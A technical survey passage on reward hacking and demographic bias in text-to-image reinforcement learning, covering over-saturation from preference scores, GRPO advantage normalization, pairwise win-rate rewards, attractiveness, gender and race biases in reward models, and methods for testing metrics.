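The score rises, and the images take on whatever look the score overvalues. Generators trained on HPS tend to produce vivid, over-saturated pictures, and those trained on an object detector tend to produce simple scenes built around one object. With enough training, the images can deteriorate badly while the score keeps rising. One likely reason is a step in GRPO that magnifies tiny differences between scores. Extra rewards and pairwise comparisons reduce these problems. There is a separate dispute about whether a generator should learn one average taste at all.

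### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of Janus-Pro, an openly available image generator, with four different rewards:

- HPS, the preference score.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects named in the prompt are in the picture.
- ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
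- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The researchers trained each copy for about 3,000 steps and tracked it with several scores, most of which were not part of its reward. Each copy improved mainly on scores similar to its own reward. The HPS copy gained on HPS and on a separate aesthetic score, but got worse at showing the right objects and matching the prompt. Its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The copies trained on the detector or ORM gained on their own rewards and lost on HPS, aesthetics and image quality. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, even HPS, although both scores are fitted to people's choices.

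The copies also developed different visual styles. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so strong that the images looked unrealistic. This fits the finding in *Follow-Your-Preference* that the images people chose in HPSv2's training data were more colourful than those they rejected. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Hong and colleagues attribute this to what these rewards measure, since a plain background doesn't lower the score if the objects are easy to recognize.

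All four copies produced distorted structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier and the gains more balanced, but the images remained over-saturated and distorted.

### Distortions that the scores overlook

To find out why training did not remove these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged only one to be free of artifacts (visual faults such as those above). The table shows how often each score rated the artifact-free image higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

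| Score | Artifact-free image higher | Tie | Other image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS's accuracy could be explained by chance. The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, so it may favour something that often accompanies artifacts, such as busy detail. The detector and ORM were right about three times out of four when they scored the two images differently, but they gave most pairs the same score. Equal scores don't train a generator to avoid artifacts such as a third arm.

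Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It uses a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether an image contains artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" has 0.6, the reward is 0.75. A program repeatedly rewrote the question, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until the answers best separated about 200 labelled images. Any overlap between those images and the 202 test pairs would make the 80% too optimistic.

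### Adding a reward for artifact-free images

The researchers then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each of the four rewards. GPT-4o rated images from the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. Each cell gives the rating without ArtifactReward, then with it.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
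| No training | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It clearly lowered the aesthetic rating only when the reward included HPS, probably because the images lost some of their exaggerated colour. Those images still rated higher on aesthetics than the untrained model's.

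Some of the extra realism may come from giving HPS less influence. In the 7B model, adding the detector to HPS raised realism from 0.475 to 0.570 without any check for artifacts. ArtifactReward raised it further, to 0.661, so it seems to have its own effect. A model produced all of these ratings, and human ratings of the same images would be stronger evidence.

The ratings also qualify the account of reward hacking. For the small model, every reward improved realism, even HPS. For the large model, HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 while raising the aesthetic rating by 0.1. Even a flawed reward may help a weak generator, which has much room for improvement, but harm a stronger one whose images start out better.

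Reinforcement learning can improve an image generator's output. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), one image from a trained generator was correct for 68.0% of the prompts, compared with 41.2% for the untrained one. A person had to pick the best of about eight images from the untrained generator to match a single image from the trained one. This comparison measures correctness, so the trained generator's images could still share an unwanted style.

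### A rising score and collapsing images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed clear reward hacking in FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion-type generator. They trained it with Flow-GRPO, which *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls the first successful use of GRPO for generating images. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but at about step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates images, the score also rose while the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

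Three other quality scores, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, rated the HPSv2-trained generator slightly above the original, even though its images were over-saturated. But its score on UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks specific details of each prompt, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Adding CLIP to the HPSv2 reward raised the UniGenBench score to 61.8 but did not fully remove the over-saturation.

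A developer could stop training before the collapse, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that early stopping does not remove the cause of reward hacking. Early stopping also requires a measure that shows when to stop, and three common quality scores would have worked poorly for that in this case.

### How normalization magnifies small gaps

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the way GRPO standardizes scores within each group. The result, an image's advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the generator towards or away from that image. Suppose four nearly identical images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.305. The calculation goes as follows:

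1. The average is 0.302.
2. Subtracting it leaves −0.002, −0.001, 0 and 0.003.
3. The standard deviation is about 0.0019.
4. Dividing by it gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

If the four images instead differ greatly and score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the gaps and the standard deviation are both 50 times larger, so the advantages are again −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The generator learns as much from a lead of 0.003, which may mean nothing, as from a lead of 0.15. Wang and colleagues call the large advantage produced by such a small lead an "illusory advantage".

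The magnified gaps do the most harm when they come from a bias, because random errors tend to cancel out. If HPSv2 scores the most colourful of several equally good images 0.003 higher than the rest, that image gets a large advantage in group after group, and the generator steadily moves towards stronger colours.

The same small bias can have a larger effect as training proceeds, because the generator's images become more alike and their scores move closer together. In the work on HPSv3++, a 2026 successor to *HPSv3*, the standard deviation of HPSv3 scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training, which makes the advantage from any given gap in scores about 30% larger. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result for language-model agents, where the minimum noise in the updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the standard deviation would quadruple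 that minimum, other things being equal.

Wang and colleagues also note that HPSv2 scores lie closer together than UnifiedReward scores and that hacking began earlier with HPSv2. This fits their explanation, but the two scorers also have different biases, which could account for the earlier hacking. Training on the same HPSv2 scores without dividing by the standard deviation would test the explanation more directly. Some versions of GRPO already omit this division.

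### Comparing images in pairs

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), which builds on this method, notes that people also often judge images by comparing them.

If the comparisons rank the four similar images from the example above in the same order as their scores, the win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. GRPO still normalizes them, giving advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The best image's advantage is smaller than before because win rates depend only on the order of the images, not on the gaps between their scores. The difference can be larger in a group of eight, the size that Wang and colleagues used. If seven images have almost the same score and one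 scores slightly higher, its advantage can approach 2.65. With win rates and a clear order from best to worst, the highest possible advantage is 1.53.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that win rates are more spread out than scores, so GRPO divides them by a larger standard deviation. This can't fully explain why win rates work better, because both kinds of reward have the same standard deviation after the division. A negligible difference can also still decide a comparison. The benefit must come from limiting extreme advantages, more reliable comparisons, or both.

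One experiment separates these two effects by keeping UnifiedReward as the scorer but converting its scores into win rates. In the example images, this alone removed much of the drift towards darkness. However, the UniGenBench result rose only from 63.6 to 64.3, while the full method, which uses a model that compares the images directly, reached 69.5. Win rates therefore seem to help with stability, and the better judge accounts for most of the improvement in following prompts. The full method was also robust to errors, still reaching 67.9 when 10% of the comparisons were reversed at random.

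Random reversals do not test for bias. If the comparing model always prefers the more colourful of two similar images, the most colourful image wins every comparison, and training will still favour colour. Win rates also make progress harder to see. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so one image can gain only if another loses. The average reward stays at 0.5 whether the images get better or worse, so developers need a separate measure to tell which is happening.

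The comparisons also take time. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons, which raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

### Fewer styles

Over-saturation is one sign of a wider loss of variety. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested FLUX.1-dev with 3,200 prompts that each specify a particular attribute, such as an artistic style or black-and-white photography. One of their measures covers the range of artistic styles in the results, and another covers the range of photographic tones. GenEval checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours. DanceGRPO is another version of GRPO for images.

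| Training | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Range of styles | Range of tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
| Corrected HPSv2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Training an image generator using Flow-GRPO with HPSv2.1 as the only reward produced the highest score, but the generator lost about three quarters of its range of styles, and the faces it generated became more alike. Adding CLIP to the reward restored much of the lost accuracy and some of the variety.

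Chen and colleagues developed the correction in the last row after finding that a glossy image's HPSv2.1 score fell when they added the word "realistic" to its prompt. They trained a vector to add to the prompt's embedding instead of choosing words by hand. The vector was trained to raise the scores of images from the unmodified generator, and the generator was then trained on the adjusted score. This may work because ordinary images already score well after the adjustment, so the generator gains less by making them glossy.

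The corrected version has the same HPSv2.1 and GenEval results as the version trained with CLIP, but nearly twice the range of styles. A generator can therefore reach a higher preference score without losing this much variety. However, the same researchers designed both the correction and the measures of variety, so a test on measures designed by others would be more convincing.

### Should everyone get the same aesthetic?

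A photographer may want blur or grain, and a satirist may want an ugly picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that training on a general preference score overrides such requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Image generators then produced images from both versions of each caption.

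Several scores were tested on whether they rated the image that better fitted the rewritten prompt above the other one. A large vision-language model that agreed well with human raters determined which image fitted better. HPSv3 was right in 38% of cases, HPSv2.1 in 57% and PickScore in 85%. CLIP, which isn't trained on people's preferences, was right in 91%. The unpolished image was nearly always the right answer, so a score could also do well by favouring unpolished images. But HPSv3's low result is good evidence that it often gives more weight to a polished look than to an explicit request. PickScore's much better result shows that scores fitted to human choices differ greatly in this respect.

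Guo and colleagues found the same tendency with 2,928 real photographs that had deliberate effects such as blur or grain. For each photograph, a generator made a clean image of the same content. HPSv3 scored both images against a prompt that specified the effect, and the clean image scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.2, while typical polished AI images score 10 to 15.

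The trained generators showed a similar bias. In about 64% of cases, a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP produced an image from the rewritten prompt that fitted that prompt no better than the ordinary image did. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore also produced more polished images than its starting model, but with no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten prompts. The harm therefore depends on the score, the generator or the strength of training, as well as on the use of human preferences.

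The usual argument for producing polished images by default is that most people like them, and there is some evidence for this. In a test of HPSv3++, 12 people compared images from two copies of the same generator on 100 prompts. One copy was trained on HPSv3++ and the other on HPSv3, and people chose the HPSv3++ copy's images in 77.5% of cases. This suggests that people can prefer the results of a better preference score, but the test didn't measure how many prefer a generator trained on such a score to one that wasn't, or what they would choose after asking for a grainy photograph.

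Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists, but they don't think it should overrule what a user asks for. They also question how well the average represents people. HPSv3's developers used only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs with over 95% confidence among annotators. This filtering removes disagreement, which is where unusual tastes would appear.

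The reply is reasonable for a prompt that doesn't mention style, since the generator has to choose some look and a popular one will satisfy more users. It is much weaker when the prompt specifies the look, because most people's preferences don't determine what that user wants. A generator can also satisfy popular taste and still follow prompts that ask for something else. Google's Nano Banana produces polished images when users ask for them, but its average HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when the prompt asked for unpopular qualities. The drop was 3.2 points for the original FLUX.1-dev and 1.1 for the FLUX version trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP.

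## Do these scores favour certain faces and groups of people?

Most preference scores rate attractive faces higher, and some also favour White-looking subjects or one gender. Generators steered by these scores produce more of the faces that score well. Researchers have found the attractiveness bias in human raters, in the scores and in the generated images, and have traced gender bias from the preference labels to a trained video generator. The evidence on race shows a large effect for two scores but depends on automatic classifiers.

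### Attractive faces in human rankings

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people rank an image higher because the person in it is attractive. They recruited 51 people online and excluded four who withdrew consent or gave incomplete answers. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, then rated every face for attractiveness from 0 to 100. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs.

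Artifacts in a generated face could both lower its rank and make it look less attractive. As the main control, the researchers therefore compared only the two real photographs in each set, none of which had a "blurry" label in the source dataset. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. If there were no such tendency, a result this strong would occur in fewer than 0.2% of studies.

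Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The bias appeared in both groups but was larger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). This difference is less certain than the bias itself, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The wording matters because preference datasets use different instructions. For Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, people click the image they personally prefer. ImageReward's annotators judged the match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness.

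The study had only 47 participants, enough to detect a tendency but too few to measure its size precisely. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so placing a face first may have raised its rating. Better lighting could also make a photograph look higher in quality and the person in it more attractive.

Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard, which ranks image generators by how often people prefer their images. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. When the AI-generated faces were much more attractive than the real ones (67.9 vs. 34.1 on average), the AI images finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive (63.5 vs. 53.7), the photographs led by 12 points. They chose the faces to create these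 gaps, so the simulation shows how attractiveness could distort a leaderboard but does not measure how much it distorts existing ones.

### Attractiveness in the scores

The researchers used a program to edit 100 photographs, changing one of 40 facial attributes at a time by a random amount. They scored the resulting 16,000 images against the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of the edits. MPS is another preference score, and the LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image's beauty without a prompt.

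| Score | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in the top five |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in the top five |

CLIP is an important control because several of the preference scores are tuned versions of it. Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with CLIP's score, so tuning on people's choices probably added most of the bias. ImageReward's instructions may explain its weaker correlation with attractiveness, but its training images also differ from those of the other scores.

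An edit meant to make a face more attractive might also make it younger or remove blemishes from the image, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They therefore also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, choosing it because it is the only one of the five preference scores trained partly on real images. Its score had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections. Attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in score, which is modest but can still matter when training pushes a generator steadily in one direction.

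### What happens to the generated faces

ReNO raises an image's score by adjusting, in small steps, the random noise that an image generator starts from, without changing the generator itself. Mannering and colleagues used it to raise HPSv2.1 scores for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", producing 5,000 images with each of three generators. A separate model predicted the attractiveness of each face on a scale from 0 to 1.

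Over 20 steps, the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, while its faces became the opposite of what the prompt asked for. HPSv2.1 scored each image against that same prompt, so a higher score should have meant a better match.

Changing the generator's weights had a similar effect. Predicted attractiveness rose during three rounds of training in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator learned from PickScore. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that Stable Diffusion already associates attractive faces with positive traits, and such training could reinforce that link.

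In a smaller ReNO test with 300 images, a classifier's gender label also changed from male to female for 61 faces and from female to male for only three. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. HPSv2.1 may therefore favour young, feminine faces. The attractiveness model also rates such faces highly, so the experiment can't separate this preference from one for attractiveness.

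The attractiveness model was trained on people's ratings of photographs and matched the attractive/unattractive label on 81% of the test photographs. Ordinary errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.15 to 0.87, but the model could be giving many AI images high scores because of their smooth skin. Human ratings of the images before and after optimization would show whether they actually became more attractive.

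### Correcting the score for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues propose a simple correction:

corrected score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

In the earlier model of a biased score, s = q + b·a, this amounts to subtracting an estimate of b·a. Suppose a face with attractiveness 0.9 scores 10.0 and one with attractiveness 0.3 scores 9.7. With β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 0.6, the corrected scores are 9.7 and 10.0, so the less attractive face now scores higher.

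The researchers choose β₀ and β₁ to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is the squared change in the scores, which keeps the correction small. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other and is zero if they are independent.

They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000. It reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across all 20 combinations of four scores and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after.

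The same model predicted attractiveness for both the correction and the test, so the test can't reveal biases that this model misses. The correction could also remove useful information. If a generator's more attractive faces also have fewer artifacts, part of their higher score reflects better image quality. Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator on the corrected score. A generator trained this way might learn to produce faces that people find attractive but the model does not rate as attractive.

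The experiments found the same bias at each stage, but the 47 participants did not supply the labels that trained the scores. Research on gender has examined the training labels themselves.

### Gender in captions

In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023), Qiu, Dou and colleagues gave early evidence that a bias in CLIPScore can spread to a model rewarded with it. They collected 92,049 photographs of men and women, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each photograph had two captions that differed only in the person's gender. For one photograph of a male nurse, CLIPScore gave 0.670 to the correct caption, "a man who is a nurse", and 0.712 to "a woman who is a nurse".

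CLIPScore's accuracy differed significantly between photographs of men and photographs of women for 55% of the professions, activities and objects tested. Chance alone would produce such differences for about 5%. The differences did not always follow stereotypes, as CLIPScore was more accurate for female soldiers and surgeons than for male ones.

The researchers then used CLIPScore as the reward for a captioning model, with the same minimum risk training that led to universal translations in the BLEURT experiments. The share of captions with the wrong gender rose slightly but statistically clearly on their photographs, from 6.3% to 6.8%. On COCO, it rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, but the margins of error overlap widely, so this could be chance.

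As an alternative, they tried CIDEr, which compares a caption's word sequences with those in human-written captions. On COCO, the error rate was 1.2% with CIDEr as the reward and 1.3% with the sum of CIDEr and CLIPScore. These differences are also too small to show that adding CIDEr reduced the errors, although the combined reward raised several measures of caption quality.

When Qiu and colleagues used the combined CLIPScore and CIDEr score only to choose between the two captions, the gender bias disappeared for every concept. Their test made this almost inevitable, because the reference captions contained the correct gender. CIDEr also varies much more than CLIPScore. For the male nurse, CIDEr was 4.0 higher for the correct caption, while CLIPScore was only 0.04 higher for the wrong one, so the combined score was higher for the correct caption. The combination is useful when reliable reference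 captions exist, but it loses CLIPScore's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need them.

### Gender from labels to videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first examined the labels behind two preference scores, HPSv2.0 and PickScore. They took pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, and grouped them by activity. Annotators preferred the images of men for 18 of 26 activities in the HPSv2.0 data, and the images of women for 11 of 18 in the PickScore data. The PickScore result could easily be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur almost half the time if there were no overall preference. A split at least as uneven as the HPSv2.0 result would occur about 8% of the time.

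Next, the researchers scored generated images of men and women against prompts that mentioned only a "person". They then trained copies of one video generator, each with a different score as the reward. They also built two scores from 2.94 million pairs, always labelling the man as the winner for one score and the woman for the other. The table gives each score's average preference for men in standard deviations (negative values favour women), followed by the percentage of men in the resulting videos, calculated from the published index of gender balance.

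| Reward | Preference for men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| No training on a preference score | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Score built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Score built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

In every case, the videos shifted towards the gender that the score favoured. The two purpose-built scores provide the best evidence that the score caused the shift, because the videos shifted in opposite directions when the researchers reversed the gender labels.

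The strength of a score's preference was a poor guide to the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the score built to favour women did. It may also have rewarded some other feature more common in videos of women. HPSv2.1's training labels are unpublished, so its preference cannot be traced all the way from labels to videos.

Three vision-language models identified the gender of the people in the videos. Their answers had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements on a sample of 400 videos, so classification errors are unlikely to explain shifts this large.

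The original generator showed mostly men, so scores that favoured women made its videos more balanced. Cai and colleagues argue that a neutral score would not have corrected the imbalance, so they did not build one. A score's bias and the bias of the resulting model therefore need separate checks.

### Sexualized images

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO to raise scores by changing only the starting noise. In one experiment, the prompts named a person's gender, and often their race and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike. A classifier sorted the images into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers counted every image above the lowest level.

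Raising PickScore had the largest effect, increasing the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin as a share of the visible person also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. None of the prompts asked for sexual content.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers may flag some groups' bodies more readily than others'. Comparing each image with its own starting point removes a constant tendency to flag women, but the classifier could still react more strongly when a woman's clothing changes than when a man's does. The bare-skin measurement supports the result because it uses a different program, which does not judge what is sexual.

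### Changes in apparent race

A second experiment used prompts that described a person's job but not their race or gender, such as a doctor working in a hospital. The generators rarely produced some groups from these prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that gave, for example, an Asian woman as the doctor. They then applied ReNO with each score. As a control, they also optimized a simple formula that was based on the amount of fine detail in the image and was not trained on any images or human choices.

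A classifier estimated race by comparing each image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of photographs of real people who reported their own race. The table gives the percentage of images in each starting group that the classifier labelled White after optimization.

| Score raised | Asian at the start (147 images) | Black at the start (461) | Latino at the start (78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
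| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 |
| Fine-detail formula (control) | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 |

The control is needed because the search had found unusual starting noise, and any change to that noise might return the image to the generator's usual output, which is often a White person. This effect could explain much of the shift for Latino subjects under several scores, but not the shift of more than 80% for Black subjects under HPS and ImageReward. When the researchers lowered the HPS score instead of raising it, 23.6% of the images of Black subjects changed to White. That is above the control but far below the 86.1% when they raised it, so the direction of the optimization matters.

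Errors in the classifier are harder to rule out. CLIP embeddings also reflect lighting, colour and style, and raising a preference score can change all of these. The reference photographs are portraits, but the generated images show people at work. Abdel Magid and colleagues publish example images in which the person's apparent race changes, but they do not report how often people agree with the classifier. The direction of the effect is convincing for HPS and ImageReward, but the exact percentages are less certain.

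The gender results depend on the setting. HPS changed 16% of the women in these workplace images to men and 13% of the men to women, whereas HPSv2.1 mostly changed men to women in the portraits from the attractiveness study. Prompts about jobs may bring out different associations from prompts that ask only for a face.

To look for the cause, the researchers scored matched sets of images designed to differ mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". This preference would push an image towards a White subject whatever the prompt. VQAScore instead ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

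For prompts about occupations, the scores tended to favour the gender that holds most jobs in that occupation in the United States, much as they favour other typical-looking subjects. The matched images sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so they are not perfect counterfactuals.

### Skin tone in real and generated faces

A score can also affect who appears in a generator's training data. Developers used the LAION aesthetic predictor to select images for training Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that this filter disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and disproportionately removed those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The images of women might include more professional photographs, so this result doesn't show that the predictor responds to gender itself.

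*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) isolated the effect of skin tone by lightening and darkening only the skin in 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated images of people. In the generated images, the LAION predictor gave darker skin higher scores. Selecting the highest-scoring image from each group of four shifted the skin tone by about one level on a six-level scale. This shift disappeared on the real faces.

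For the real photographs, the predictor generally scored the unedited version highest and gave lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker. Scores fell by a similar amount when Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. PickScore gave similar results, which suggests that both scores depended mainly on the editing rather than on skin tone. HPSv2 scores barely changed with the edits, but selecting images by those small differences still made the chosen skin tone slightly lighter in real photographs and darker in generated images.

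Xu states that these results neither confirm nor refute the findings on race, because changing the lightness of the skin leaves hair and facial features unchanged. But they show that a bias measured on generated faces may disappear or reverse on real ones. Some of the matched images that Abdel Magid and colleagues used are synthetic faces, so the biases measured on them may not hold for real faces. The evidence on attractiveness has been checked on real faces for HPSv3, whose scores rose with attractiveness in both the edited and the real photographs.

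## How can a measure be tested and corrected before it is used?

A developer can test a measure by changing one attribute of an image or text and checking whether the score changes in the same way as people's judgements. The developer can then use the score for a small round of selection or training. If these tests reveal a bias, the developer can specify what the measure should compare, retrain it, correct its labels or combine it with other measures. Many corrections work only if the developer knows which attribute is at fault. A sample of human choices can correct labels even when the developer doesn't know this, but it doesn't remove any bias that people share.

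### A three-step test

Researchers have used each of these steps, though rarely all three on the same measure:

1. Change one attribute and keep everything else the same. In the simple model of a biased score, s = q + b·a, the resulting change in the score gives an estimate of b.
2. Show people the same versions and ask a question that matches the purpose of the score. The attribute causes a bias only if the score and the people respond to it differently.
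3. Select or train on the score at a small scale, then inspect the winners by eye and with an unrelated measure.

Suppose a furniture seller wants to use DreamSim to check that generated pictures show the right chair, whatever the lighting. The seller takes 200 daylight pictures and makes two versions of each, one in warm evening light and one still in daylight but with an armrest missing. The evening light lowers the similarity to the original by 0.06 on average, and the missing armrest lowers it by 0.04. When people are asked which version shows the same chair, they choose the one in evening light 95% of the time. DreamSim would usually choose the one with the missing armrest, so it is biased for this purpose.

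For the third step, the developer generates 16 pictures of each of 50 chairs, with half the pictures set in daylight. For each chair, the developer keeps the picture that DreamSim scores highest. If 85% of the winners are in daylight, the bias affects selection. Someone then looks through the winners for other faults, and a vision-language model checks each chair against a list of its parts.

The first step covers only attributes that someone thought to test, and an edit can change more than intended. For example, relighting a picture may also blur the fabric, and in the skin tone edits, the editing itself seems to have lowered scores. An equally large edit to something irrelevant can serve as a control. The second step misses biases that people share with the measure, and its result depends on the question asked.

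The third step can end too early or rely on a measure that is too closely related. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports how four scores changed when CLIP was the only reward for an image generator. ICT, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches its text, and HP is a preference score like HPS.

| Score | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
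| CLIP (the reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

A developer who stopped after 200 steps would have seen the CLIP score rise with almost no loss on the preference scores. A developer who checked only ICT would have seen no problem even after 400 steps.

Suppose a text similarity score should reward keeping a reference's facts, regardless of phrasing. In *Focus On Facts*, Maximus Adeola starts from a sentence about charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. One version changes only "magnesium" to "beryllium", while another keeps all the facts but rewrites the sentence in a wordy style. People asked which version reports the same facts should choose the wordy one. F2LLM-v2-80M, a small embedding model, ranked the altered copy above the rewrite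 in 99.58% of 8,327 such cases. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

This test changes length as well as style, because the rewrites average 574 words and the altered copies 116. A rewrite in the new style at the original length would separate the two. A language model wrote both versions, and Adeola did not have people check them, so some rewrites may have lost or changed a fact. The second step would catch many of these cases.

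To finish the test, the developer could generate 16 paraphrases of each reference, keep the one with the highest similarity score, and count its factual errors. A program that compares every name and number with the reference could find errors without relying on the similarity measure. The program would miss a reversed cause and effect, so someone should also read a sample of the selected paraphrases.

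### Telling the measure what to compare

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, from July 2026, introduces TPIPS, a metric that scores how similar two images are in a respect named by a short phrase, such as "dog pose". A language model wrote the prompts for the metric's training data in sets of three that differ in five to seven factors. For each factor, two of the three images should match and one should differ, and which image differs varies by factor. For example, one dog might be the only one lying down, while another is the only one in autumn woods.

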